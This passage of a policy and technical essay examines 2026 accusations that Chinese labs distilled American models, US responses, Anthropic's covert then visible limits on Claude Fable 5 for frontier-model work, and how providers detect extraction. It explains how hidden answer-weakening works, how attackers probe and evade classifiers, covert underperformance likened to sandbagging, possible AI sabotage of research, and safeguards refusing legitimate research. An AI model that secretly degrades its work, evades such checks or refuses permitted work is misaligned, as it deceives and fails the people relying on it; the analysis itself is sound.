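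These errors suggest that the agencies listed the models each company had used without checking which could have contributed to which product. They don't show that the extraction never happened. The errors matter most for R1, because its release did more than any other to convince people that Chinese companies had nearly caught up. The original R1 may have learned from OpenAI's models, but it can't have learned from the Claude models on the list.

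Moonshot had time to use Fable 5's answers to train Kimi K3, but only in the last stages of K3's training. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports that by 22 July a senior White House official was accusing Moonshot of having distilled it to build K3. That left Moonshot six weeks at most, and pretraining took 45 days even for Olmo 3, a far smaller model.

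### How much extraction explains

The agencies write that the size and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the core of these companies' work. The size does show that the companies thought Claude's answers were worth the money and trouble, but it doesn't show that they needed them.

The table converts 16 million exchanges into tokens to give a better idea of how much data the companies obtained. It compares the result with the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix and the 20 billion in its fine-tuning set.

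| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Share of the pretraining mix | Compared with the fine-tuning set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16 billion | 0.3% | 0.8 times |
| 10,000 | 160 billion | 2.7% | 8 times |
| 25,000 | 400 billion | 6.8% | 20 times |

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and helped to develop Olmo 3, assumed the two higher figures in his own estimate. The lowest is closer to the agencies' loose description of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". It may also be more realistic for coding agents. An agent resends its files and the session history to the model at every step, so most of the text in an exchange comes from the customer, and the student model learns only from the text the teacher model adds.

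Under all three assumptions, the companies got far too little text to replace pretraining, but about enough, or much more than enough, to fill a fine-tuning set. Including Alibaba's later campaign, which was 1.8 times as large as the other three combined, doesn't change that conclusion.

Lambert says the benefits of distillation are very uneven. A company that lacks good training data for a skill can improve quickly by distilling a model that already performs it well. Claude was especially useful for distilling agentic skills in early 2026 because no other model matched it on agentic tasks, but he expected that advantage to fade within months. Much of the other use is more routine, such as cleaning up data the company already owns, which several providers' models can do.

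Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for its next model, and guesses that a small team made them without the knowledge of most of the company. He is probably right about their effect on a large general-purpose model, but he may be too dismissive, because that many exchanges would help a lot with one narrow skill. A thousand examples were enough to change how the s1 model reasoned. Harvey's 1,750 practice tasks, with eight attempts at each, needed 14,000 gradings per pass, so 150,000 exchanges would have been enough for ten passes.

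The agencies also call the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The 150,000 exchanges would have cost about $190,000, or 3% of that sum, assuming 25,000 output tokens each and Fable 5's price of $50 per million. This estimate excludes the other providers' models that DeepSeek used, and the exchanges were probably for a later model than V3. But the $5.6 million also leaves out staff and experiments, which must have cost far more than the distilled data.

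Anthropic and Lambert agree that the shortage of chips in China is one cause of the campaigns. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power. A company with more money than chips can pay an American provider to run a model on the provider's chips, then keep the text the model produces. On his assumptions, MiniMax's exchanges would have cost at most about $16 million at Fable's price. MiniMax could afford that, since Denain and Wu put the cost of its research computing at $141 million.

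Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on American models, so observers are wrong to take it as proof that export controls on chips have failed. Lambert thinks Anthropic is right to be concerned but doubts that distillation was crucial, partly because the best models now need large amounts of reinforcement learning, which the Chinese companies' published research shows they are very good at. He thinks that fully preventing distillation is close to impossible and that restricting chip sales would have much more effect.

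Benchmark results don't show which of them is right. SCSP compares the best American and Chinese models on an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023 and about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9, and a later comparison put Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. So most of the narrowing came before the campaigns for which Anthropic has published counts, and the gap grew during a year in which, according to the agencies, several companies were extracting on a large scale. It might have grown faster without the extraction. SCSP says benchmarks can't distinguish gains due to distillation from those due to the companies' own engineering, which it considers real. Lambert adds that Chinese companies approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look closer to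 the frontier than they are.

Even Wildeford and Bearman, who argue for sanctions, call the size of distillation's effect "unclear and disputed". They compare the situation to the supposed "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials overestimated Soviet strength and planned badly as a result. Washington could make the same mistake if distillation makes Chinese companies look more independent than they are. One reader objected that their article treats the threat as existential while admitting that nobody knows how big it is. They also argue that the campaigns are cheap enough for even a modest benefit to make them worth repeating, which would presumably be their reply.

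A company could settle much of this by training the same base model twice, once with answers from the American models in its post-training data and once without. The accused companies are the ones able to do this, and they have strong reasons to keep the results private. Just Security, a legal and policy site, notes that the gain from any one campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill being copied and on how well the company can use the data.

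The evidence fits Lambert's account better than the agencies'. Extraction probably helped several companies build good coding agents sooner. It can't have supplied the pretraining or most of the reinforcement learning behind their models, and the advisory contains no measurement to support the claim that extraction is the core of their strategy.

### The White House memorandum and the bills in Congress

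The US government had started to respond in April. On the 23rd, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum, NSTM-4, saying that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He was more careful than the agencies would be in September, acknowledging that distilled models fall short of the original's full performance, Asia Times reports. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he objected that they appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost and can lose their safeguards.

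Kratsios committed the administration to sharing information with AI companies, helping them coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web points out that the memorandum is not binding and includes no sanctions. It came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, which may be one reason the threat was vague. The day after the memorandum, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, Trump signed a further memorandum on military AI. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, it also orders the protection of frontier models from Chinese distillation.

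Congress is considering a stronger measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 April and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee a week later. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government would have to determine within 180 days which foreign entities have extracted American frontier models and which have supplied the fraudulent accounts. It would publish their names and report to Congress, with annual updates for three years. Officials would then vote on adding them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign companies. Anyone who wants to sell controlled American technology to a listed company needs a licence, which the government normally refuses. The president could also freeze a company's assets and block its transactions under emergency economic powers, but would not have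 to. Just Security sees this discretion as useful because a threat that the president can withdraw gives the other side a reason to stop.

Critics say the bill's definition of the offence relies too heavily on breach of a provider's terms of service, according to *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*, a Taiwanese news report (何, 2026). Those terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect decide what counts as grounds for federal sanctions. The critics want the offence to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence for every name on the list, because the government might otherwise rely on what AI companies tell it. That request is sensible, given the impossible dates in the September advisory.

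Sanctions could also hurt American companies. Just Security warns that cloud providers would have to screen their customers, and that freezing a company's assets would raise hard questions for American firms that build products on Chinese open-weight models. Harvey and Cursor are two such firms. A listing alone restricts what Americans may sell to Moonshot, and copies of Kimi they have already downloaded would keep working. Blocking sanctions, which freeze assets, go further and could affect the licences under which American firms use Kimi.

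Wildeford and Bearman also propose using a law that lets the president sanction foreigners who benefit from the theft of trade secrets. The government first used that law in February 2026. It covers anyone who gives significant support to the theft, so it could apply to the resellers too. But a court would first have to accept that a model's answers, which the provider sells to any paying customer, can together count as a trade secret. Wildeford and Bearman admit that this would be a new interpretation.

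The government has imposed none of these sanctions so far. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), it had not added any of the accused companies to the Entity List over distillation as of October. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the House bill and the government to use the list. Lawmakers could attach the House bill to the annual defence bill. If the House bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

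In October, members of both parties proposed a milder bill that would have the government's standards institute, NIST, help companies counter foreign distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One of its sponsors said that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

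Government guidance on antitrust law could make the agencies' third recommendation easier to carry out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but because they are competitors, their lawyers worry that sharing more could break antitrust law. According to Just Security, exchanging narrow technical signs of an attack would probably be legal, but cautious lawyers will hold companies back until the government confirms it. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission gave that kind of confirmation for ordinary cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress wrote a similar protection into law the following year. Without a similar assurance, each AI company has to rely mainly on its own defences, such as those Anthropic added in October to protect Claude's reasoning.

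### China's reply

China's government rejected the advisory the day after it came out. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to the Xinhua report *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique and accused the United States of trying to monopolise computing power and data. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports but credited China's progress to its own strength in science and technology, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

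*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), from the same state-run newspaper, complains that the agencies provided no evidence. The advisory does name models, dates and methods, but readers have to take most of it on trust, and some of the dates are wrong. The ministry defends distillation as a technique, which does not answer the agencies' objection, because they also call the technique legitimate. They object to false accounts and breaches of terms of service, and the ministry's statement does not deny either.

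The ministry also accuses the United States of a double standard, since American companies have distilled Chinese models. The comparison is weak when the Chinese developer has published the model's weights and allows others to build on them, as Moonshot does with Kimi. xAI is a better example of a double standard, because Elon Musk has admitted that it trained models on OpenAI's data, yet the agencies mention its Grok only as a victim. Lambert recalls that American academics and small developers also used to worry about breaking the same rules, and that no provider took action against them.

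The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against Chinese AI companies on the pretext of distillation. It did not say what they would be, and it offered talks, noting that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. One option would be for Chinese developers to stop publishing new open-weight models. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American startups have asked the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models.

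## Claude Fable 5 and the refusal to help build frontier models

According to the US agencies, MiniMax's staff collected Claude's answers and also had Claude Code write and improve the company's own software. A ban on distillation alone would not have stopped the coding help. Anthropic tried to limit this kind of help when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

In its launch announcement on 9 June, Anthropic said that classifiers would pass requests in three areas (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user would be told. A fourth area appeared only on page 13 of the 319-page system card. It covered requests "targeting frontier LLM [large language model] development", such as building pretraining pipelines or distributed training infrastructure, or designing AI chips. Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would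 make the answers less effective without telling the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the announcement, reproduces the passage from the system card.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could still have affected a large share of those organisations' own traffic. That share would be at least 30% if they used Claude as much as the average customer, or about 3% if they used it ten times as much.

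### How to weaken a model's answers

The system card named three methods. One of them, prompt modification, changes the text of a request before the model reads it, for example by adding an instruction to keep the answer general.

A steering vector changes the model's internal state. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. By comparing these lists when a model shows some trait and when it doesn't, researchers can find another list, v, that represents the trait. They can then add a multiple of it while the model runs:

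h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α weakens it. A provider could, for example, use a negative α to make the model less careful with training code.

The third method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small set of extra weights, as Harvey did with LoRA. A provider can train these weights to make the model worse at one subject, then switch them on only for flagged requests.

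With all three methods the user is still talking to Fable, so the change is hard to notice. But weakening one ability without disturbing others is difficult. Anthropic reports that early prototypes made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly and produced signs of apparent distress, which the company monitors in its models. The version it launched did not increase those signs.

### Two days of protest

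Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, imagined Claude telling someone who used AI to study Alzheimer's disease that it was "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part.

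The programmer Simon Willison made a narrower complaint in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). He objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. He also thought the justification, that models might soon improve themselves, sounded rather like science fiction.

Anthropic changed the policy late on 10 June, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests did. The next day it rewrote the passage in the system card, and the new version has no estimate of the traffic affected. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*,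 called the change good news but said that dropping the restriction would be much better.

Anthropic then suspended Fable for everyone on 12 June, for a different reason. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the US government had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, reportedly because Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity safeguards. Fable later returned with the visible version of the limit on frontier development still in place.

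### Why Anthropic hid the limit

In a statement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it chose invisible safeguards so it could release Fable quickly. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could target an invisible one more narrowly and wrongly flag very few requests.

The concern about probing is serious. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites a prompt, using only whether a classifier flagged the last version. It found prompts that defeated Anthropic's classifiers across many requests. A notice that a prompt was flagged gives an attacker this information after one attempt. If the model gets somewhat worse without a notice, the attacker has to measure how much worse. For example, if it completes a task 60% of the time normally and 50% of the time when weakened,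 telling these apart takes about 390 attempts with each of two wordings, by the common statistical standard of 5% significance and 80% power.

At $10 an attempt, that would cost $7,800, which is trivial for a company training a frontier model but a lot for a graduate student. Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would work. One thought a Chinese laboratory would spend a few hours learning the pattern and then treat weakened answers as refusals. Another doubted that this would be easy for someone who had never seen Fable's full-strength work on AI research. At that price, a well-funded rival could probably learn to spot weakened answers on the tasks it cared about most, so secrecy would have worked best against people Anthropic was not trying to stop.

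Another question in the essay is why Anthropic didn't hide its safeguards against cyberattacks, where a successful jailbreak could do more damage. The reason may be a lack of time, since Anthropic had been running other classifiers for a while and this restriction was new.

Hidden weakening can also corrupt research, which a refusal can't. If a researcher asks Fable to program two training methods and compare them, and the safeguard weakens its work on one, the researcher may publish the wrong conclusion. If Fable refuses, the researcher loses an hour and uses another model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have known which results to doubt, so even people whose requests never triggered the safeguard had reason to distrust Fable.

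Users can't report mistakes that they can't see, either. The essay argues that complaints about earlier safeguards helped Anthropic make them more precise, and that a hidden safeguard could gradually expand without anyone noticing. It also compares the policy to a behavior that safety researchers fear from AI itself, in which a model appears to help while deliberately doing worse than it can. Lambert similarly wrote in Interconnects that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling him is "categorically misaligned". Here, though, the provider had made the model behave this way, and the model had no hidden aims of its own.

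Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag innocent requests more often, and this soon happened to one of the essay's readers. Fable switched the conversation to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking the mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The reader said the work was good enough that they would not have spotted the switch without the notice. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, said the safeguards in general were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

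Even so, most researchers are better off with more interruptions that they can see than with hidden weakening. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic counted fallbacks to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Mythos 5 scored 88%. Safeguards for other subjects, especially cybersecurity, probably caused most of those fallbacks. But because the fallbacks were visible, Anthropic could count them and explain the lower score, which an outside evaluator couldn't do if the weakening were hidden.

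### What the restriction covers now

The restriction applies to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The page describes "a narrow set" of tasks and gives three examples: distributed training infrastructure, AI chip design, and writing kernels for "certain non-standard chips". It doesn't mention pretraining pipelines, which were on the original list. Both lists are only examples, so a request about a pretraining pipeline might still trigger the classifier.

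The example about kernels is new, and it fits a reason Anthropic gave after the protests. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the United States and its allies have an edge in chips and in the software that runs them at full potential. Anthropic did not want Claude to help adversaries optimise their own chips. "Non-standard" therefore probably includes Chinese chips, but the help page doesn't define the term, which could also cover a chip from an American startup.

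In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests about frontier development now go to Opus 5, and the user sees which model answered. The rest of the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back to Fable 5. Even then, the same request may be flagged again because it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document can trigger them even if the user's question is harmless.

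API customers get a refusal labelled "frontier_llm" unless they set up the fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, harmless machine learning work can trigger this label.

Anthropic charges for these refusals even when Claude has produced no output, which it says is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. At Fable 5's launch price, a refused request containing 100,000 tokens of code would cost $1. If Opus then answers, the customer also pays for that answer, minus a credit for reprocessing the conversation. An early developer guide on longform.social says refusals before any output were free, so Anthropic probably added the charge later.

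Anthropic charges the same way for refusals related to biology and distillation, and says that as of September these categories had its lowest rates of false positives. Its help page doesn't list the rates. The charge makes it more expensive to search for wording that gets past the classifier, but researchers flagged by mistake also pay it.

Anthropic says the contractual ban on building competing models is standard across the industry. Enforcing it by limiting the model's engineering help was unusual. In June, Understanding AI judged that Fable's filters as a whole were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol trained a small language model from scratch in Singularity-Bench, so any limits OpenAI has do not prevent work at that scale.

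### Identical requests from different people

A provider can recognise distillation partly by its volume. A single answer is almost useless to someone copying a model, so the large extraction campaigns ran to millions of exchanges. But a single answer to an engineering question can be valuable if it explains why a training run on a thousand chips keeps crashing. The API charges for Opus 5.5's whole pretraining run in Singularity-Bench were too small to stand out on any company's bill.

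The classifier therefore has to judge a request by its text, which often doesn't include the purpose. An engineer at a rival company and a doctoral student may paste in the same error message and ask for the same fix. Even when the purpose is known, it can be hard to classify. Olmo 3, for example, required a pretraining pipeline and distributed training, but it was an open research project and far from the frontier.

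Rival projects are also rare compared with ordinary machine learning work. The table uses invented numbers for a million requests to show how this rarity affects a fairly accurate classifier that catches 90% of requests from rival projects and wrongly flags 2% of similar requests from ordinary work.

| Who sent the requests | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A rival building a frontier model | 100 | 90 |
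| People doing similar work for other reasons | 10,000 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 989,900 | 0 |

The classifier flags 290 requests, or 0.03% of the total, which happens to match Anthropic's original estimate. But only 31% of the flagged requests come from the rival. A researcher in the second group who makes 100 requests a day is wrongly flagged about twice a day. Reducing the error rate from 2% to 0.5% would raise the rival's share of the flags to 64%.

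A determined rival can also make its requests look less suspicious by removing the project's name, splitting a large problem into small questions about networking or memory, and asking each one in a fresh session. An honest researcher has no reason to hide anything and is likely to give Claude the whole project folder, which contains more that the classifier could flag.

### The case for refusing

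Anthropic's reasons for limiting this kind of help amount to the following argument:

1. Frontier models now speed up the development of new models.
2. Other developers could use this help to build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's without equally good safeguards.
3. The developers most likely to do so will ignore a ban in the terms of service.
4. Anthropic therefore has to enforce the ban in the product itself.

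When Anthropic released Fable 5, its findings only moderately supported the claim that models speed up AI development. In the same system card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable, did not seem close to replacing its researchers and engineers. Anthropic also saw no sustained doubling of its rate of progress due to AI. METR tested an early version and thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks.

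But a model can give valuable help long before it can replace anyone, and METR's October study of Anthropic has since strengthened the evidence. It's reasonable to assume that a rival gains something from this help, though how much still depends on its chips.

It is harder to establish whether faster rivals make the world more dangerous. Anthropic admitted in its February 2026 Risk Report that it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers risk overall. Faster development leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, and less time for governments to respond. But it could also help democracies keep their lead over authoritarian countries, and it could bring very advanced AI before computing hardware becomes extremely plentiful, which might make later progress less sudden.

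Some of these considerations depend on which developer speeds up. Helping an American laboratory with good safeguards might preserve the democracies' lead, while helping a careless one abroad would erode it. Anthropic's stated concern is about developers that don't "necessarily" have matching safeguards, but its restriction limits help for everyone who asks about the listed tasks, including companies that take safety seriously.

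Critics therefore suspected that Anthropic was mainly protecting its lead. According to Goldman, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the claim that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. His complaint should worry anyone who takes the dangers seriously, because if people come to think that a safety rule is really a commercial one, they will be less willing to accept the next one.

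Lambert made a more specific objection in Interconnects. He accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict biology and cybersecurity and had done so consistently. But he asked why AI research was the only restricted subject without a classifier and a visible downgrade, and concluded that Anthropic was mixing reasonable safety policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". After Anthropic made the restriction visible, he praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair the broken trust. The change resolved his question about the classifier, but his worry about entrenchment still applies to the visible version.

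Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group fast.ai, proposed the opposite rule, under which the laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else could. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports his argument that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition", but another laboratory could use the model to build a better one. Howard was right, though, that Anthropic kept using its strongest model for its own research while limiting what others could do with it. The company has said it would not pause alone, because the least cautious developers could catch up. The 14-day delay that Amodei announced in November moves very slightly toward Howard's proposal.

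Anthropic also has a safety reason unrelated to rivals' safeguards. If Claude turned out to have harmful aims, it could do a lot of damage by sabotaging research at another company that trains frontier models, where Anthropic can't monitor it well. Limiting Fable's help with building frontier models gives such companies less reason to rely on it. Anthropic considers such sabotage unlikely, so this reason adds only a little to its case for the limits.

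The best-supported claim is that some developers ignore the terms of service. If Anthropic and the US agencies are right about the fraudulent accounts, several Chinese companies have already ignored them on a large scale. A contract does little to stop a customer who signs up under a false name, whereas a classifier can refuse a request without knowing who sent it.

The last step assumes that a refusal slows those developers down enough to justify the burden on everyone else. This is doubtful because they can use other models. Opus 4.8, the original fallback, could do much of the work. On Anthropic's test of speeding up the training code for a small model, which the company reran in June after fixing a bug, Mythos 5 made the code 70 times as fast on average, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also sells Opus 5.5, the best agent in Singularity-Bench. A rival that can't use Fable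 for this work loses only the advantage Fable has over the next best model it can get, and that advantage shrinks whenever a competitor catches up.

The safeguards also hinder some research that could make AI safer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that people who study safer ways to pretrain models, or how models work internally, write much the same code as people building frontier models. Several of the author's friends who do such research could not tell whether their work would trigger the hidden safeguard and were reluctant to use Fable at all. The visible version removes that uncertainty, but these researchers still get a weaker model when the classifier flags them. Slowing them down is a real drawback if the concern is that other developers lack good safeguards, because these researchers invent and publish safeguards.

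The case for refusal is strongest for a few tasks that matter greatly to a frontier project but hardly at all to most academics, such as making adversaries' chips run faster. It is much weaker for distributed training in general, which universities and nonprofit labs also need.

Anthropic could reduce the harm by checking who its users are. It already runs verification programmes that relax some restrictions for work in biology and cybersecurity. For machine learning researchers, the help page offers only a way to report wrongly blocked requests. A programme for universities and safety groups would let them use Fable's full capabilities, and a rival would have to pass an identity check as well as find wording that gets past the restrictions. It would also let Anthropic decide who counts as a legitimate AI researcher, and the essay already raises the concern that too few people make such decisions.

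## Detecting extraction and hiding the model's reasoning

Unlike engineering help, copying a model takes at least a thousand answers and usually far more, so a provider can look for a pattern across requests. A single request reveals little, because a teacher who asks Claude for a worked solution to an algebra problem may send exactly the same prompt as a company collecting worked solutions to copy the model.

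### How providers look for extraction

Classifiers can check every prompt and every answer. Anthropic uses several to detect, among other things, prompts that try to get Claude to write out reasoning for use as training data. OpenAI runs one classifier on incoming prompts and another on its models' outputs, including the values they pass to software tools, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI also uses previously successful attacks to train its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning while still answering people who just want an explanation.

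Providers also compare accounts with each other. When Anthropic investigated DeepSeek's campaign, it found accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests with the same timing, as if one program were dividing the work between them. An operator can easily reword its prompts, but it's harder to give thousands of accounts separate payment methods and believable usage patterns.

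Identity checks make such accounts harder to open. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because people most often exploited those to set up false accounts. Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for any business that lets others connect directly to OpenAI's models, 日本時事新聞 reports. A company that only builds a model into its own app is exempt. Resellers that work through false accounts are unlikely to apply, so the rule will mainly give OpenAI a simple reason to ban the ones it finds.

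Banning accounts one at a time achieves little because, Anthropic says, a new account replaces each one it bans in a reseller's network. These networks also spread their traffic across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so Anthropic shares technical indicators of extraction with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.

### Why one flagged request proves little

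Suppose a provider receives one billion legitimate requests and 100,000 extraction requests. Its classifier catches 90% of the extraction requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate ones. These numbers are invented.

| | Requests | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Legitimate | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flags are correct, because extraction, like rival engineering work, is rare. In terms of odds:

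odds after a flag = odds before × (0.9 / 0.001) = (1 / 10,000) × 900 = 0.09

A flag multiplies the odds that a request is an extraction attempt by 900, but only to 9 to 100. If the provider banned the sender of every flagged request, it would act on about 11 legitimate requests for each extraction attempt.

Judging whole accounts works much better. Suppose every account sends 1,000 requests, so there are a million honest accounts and 100 extracting ones. An honest account collects one false flag on average, and an extracting account collects about 900 flags. If the provider acts only on accounts with ten or more flags, it catches all 100 extractors. There is about a 10% chance that it wrongly catches any of the million honest accounts, provided that the classifier's mistakes are independent.

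In practice, the classifier's mistakes on an account's requests aren't independent. A tutoring company asks for worked solutions all day, so a classifier that mistakes one of its requests for extraction will probably mistake many. If 100 of the honest accounts do work that the classifier flags 5% of the time, each will collect about 50 flags, and half of the accounts the provider catches will be innocent. The provider needs other evidence, such as who pays for the account, to distinguish the tutoring company from someone copying the model.

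A copier can also spread its requests thinly. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, and some resellers mix extraction with other customers' requests. Suppose the same 100,000 extraction requests come from 20,000 accounts, each of which sends five of them among 995 ordinary ones. The provider now has to choose between missing most of the campaign and punishing thousands of honest customers:

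| Flags needed before the provider acts | Extracting accounts caught, out of 20,000 | Honest accounts caught, out of a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 50 | Probably none |
| 5 | About 16,000 | About 3,600 |

Linking the accounts largely solves this problem. If payment records tie all 20,000 accounts to one operator, the provider can add up their flags. The total will be about 110,000, compared with about 20,000 for the same number of honest accounts, and chance cannot explain a difference that large.

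### What a provider gains by hiding reasoning

Detection will always miss some extraction, so providers also try to make the outputs less useful to copiers. They began by replacing readable reasoning traces with summaries, because a student model usually learns much more from a trace than from an answer alone.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes an experiment that tested how much protection hiding a model's reasoning provides. OpenAI was particularly concerned about hacking skills, which Anthropic accuses Zhipu of distilling from leading American models. The teacher, a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a student model on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives the two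 copies' scores on two security tests. ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known flaws in browsers and other software.

| | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

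For these scores, each student could use up to about 520,000 tokens. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the order on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, with the student trained on summaries scoring 18.0% and the other 13.6%. The other student may have learned to reason at length and run out of tokens.

OpenAI concludes that protecting the full traces limits how much ability a copier can take. The table supports this, but the protection is only partial. After reinforcement learning, the student that saw only summaries reached 73% of the full-trace student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after enough reinforcement learning, a student can gain about as much from what GPT, Claude and Gemini already show their users as from full traces.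 Its experiments used small models and school and competition mathematics, while OpenAI's tested a harder skill and included only a little reinforcement learning, so both results could be right.

If they are, hiding traces most hurts a copier that is short of chips, because a company with plenty can make up for missing traces with more reinforcement learning. Hiding traces may therefore slow the accused Chinese companies more than it would slow a rich American competitor.

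Anthropic and OpenAI return encrypted blocks of reasoning, which save an agent from working out its plan again at every request. The blocks also give every API user, including those trying to copy the model, an unreadable copy of the reasoning.

### The campaign that OpenAI stopped in July

In the summer of 2026, the operators of a distillation campaign extracted hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, they did not break the company's encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored user conversations. The campaign therefore threatened OpenAI's technology rather than its customers' privacy.

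Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity OpenAI observed began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted the same pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

Those 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over the two days. A rule based on heavy use would have missed nearly all of them, so OpenAI must have detected them through something the prompts or the accounts had in common. These figures count attempts, and OpenAI has not said how many succeeded. Even a low success rate could have been worth the effort, because s1 needed only a thousand traces. If one attempt in ten had worked, the two days would have produced 1,600.

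OpenAI's attribution is harder to assess than Anthropic's was when it accused Moonshot in February. OpenAI says people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but that it doesn't know whether all the activity was related. Anthropic described the kinds of records it used, whereas OpenAI published no technical evidence for the link and told Johnson that it was sharing nothing more "for security reasons". OpenAI may have equally good evidence, and the charge is more plausible because two companies have accused the same firm.

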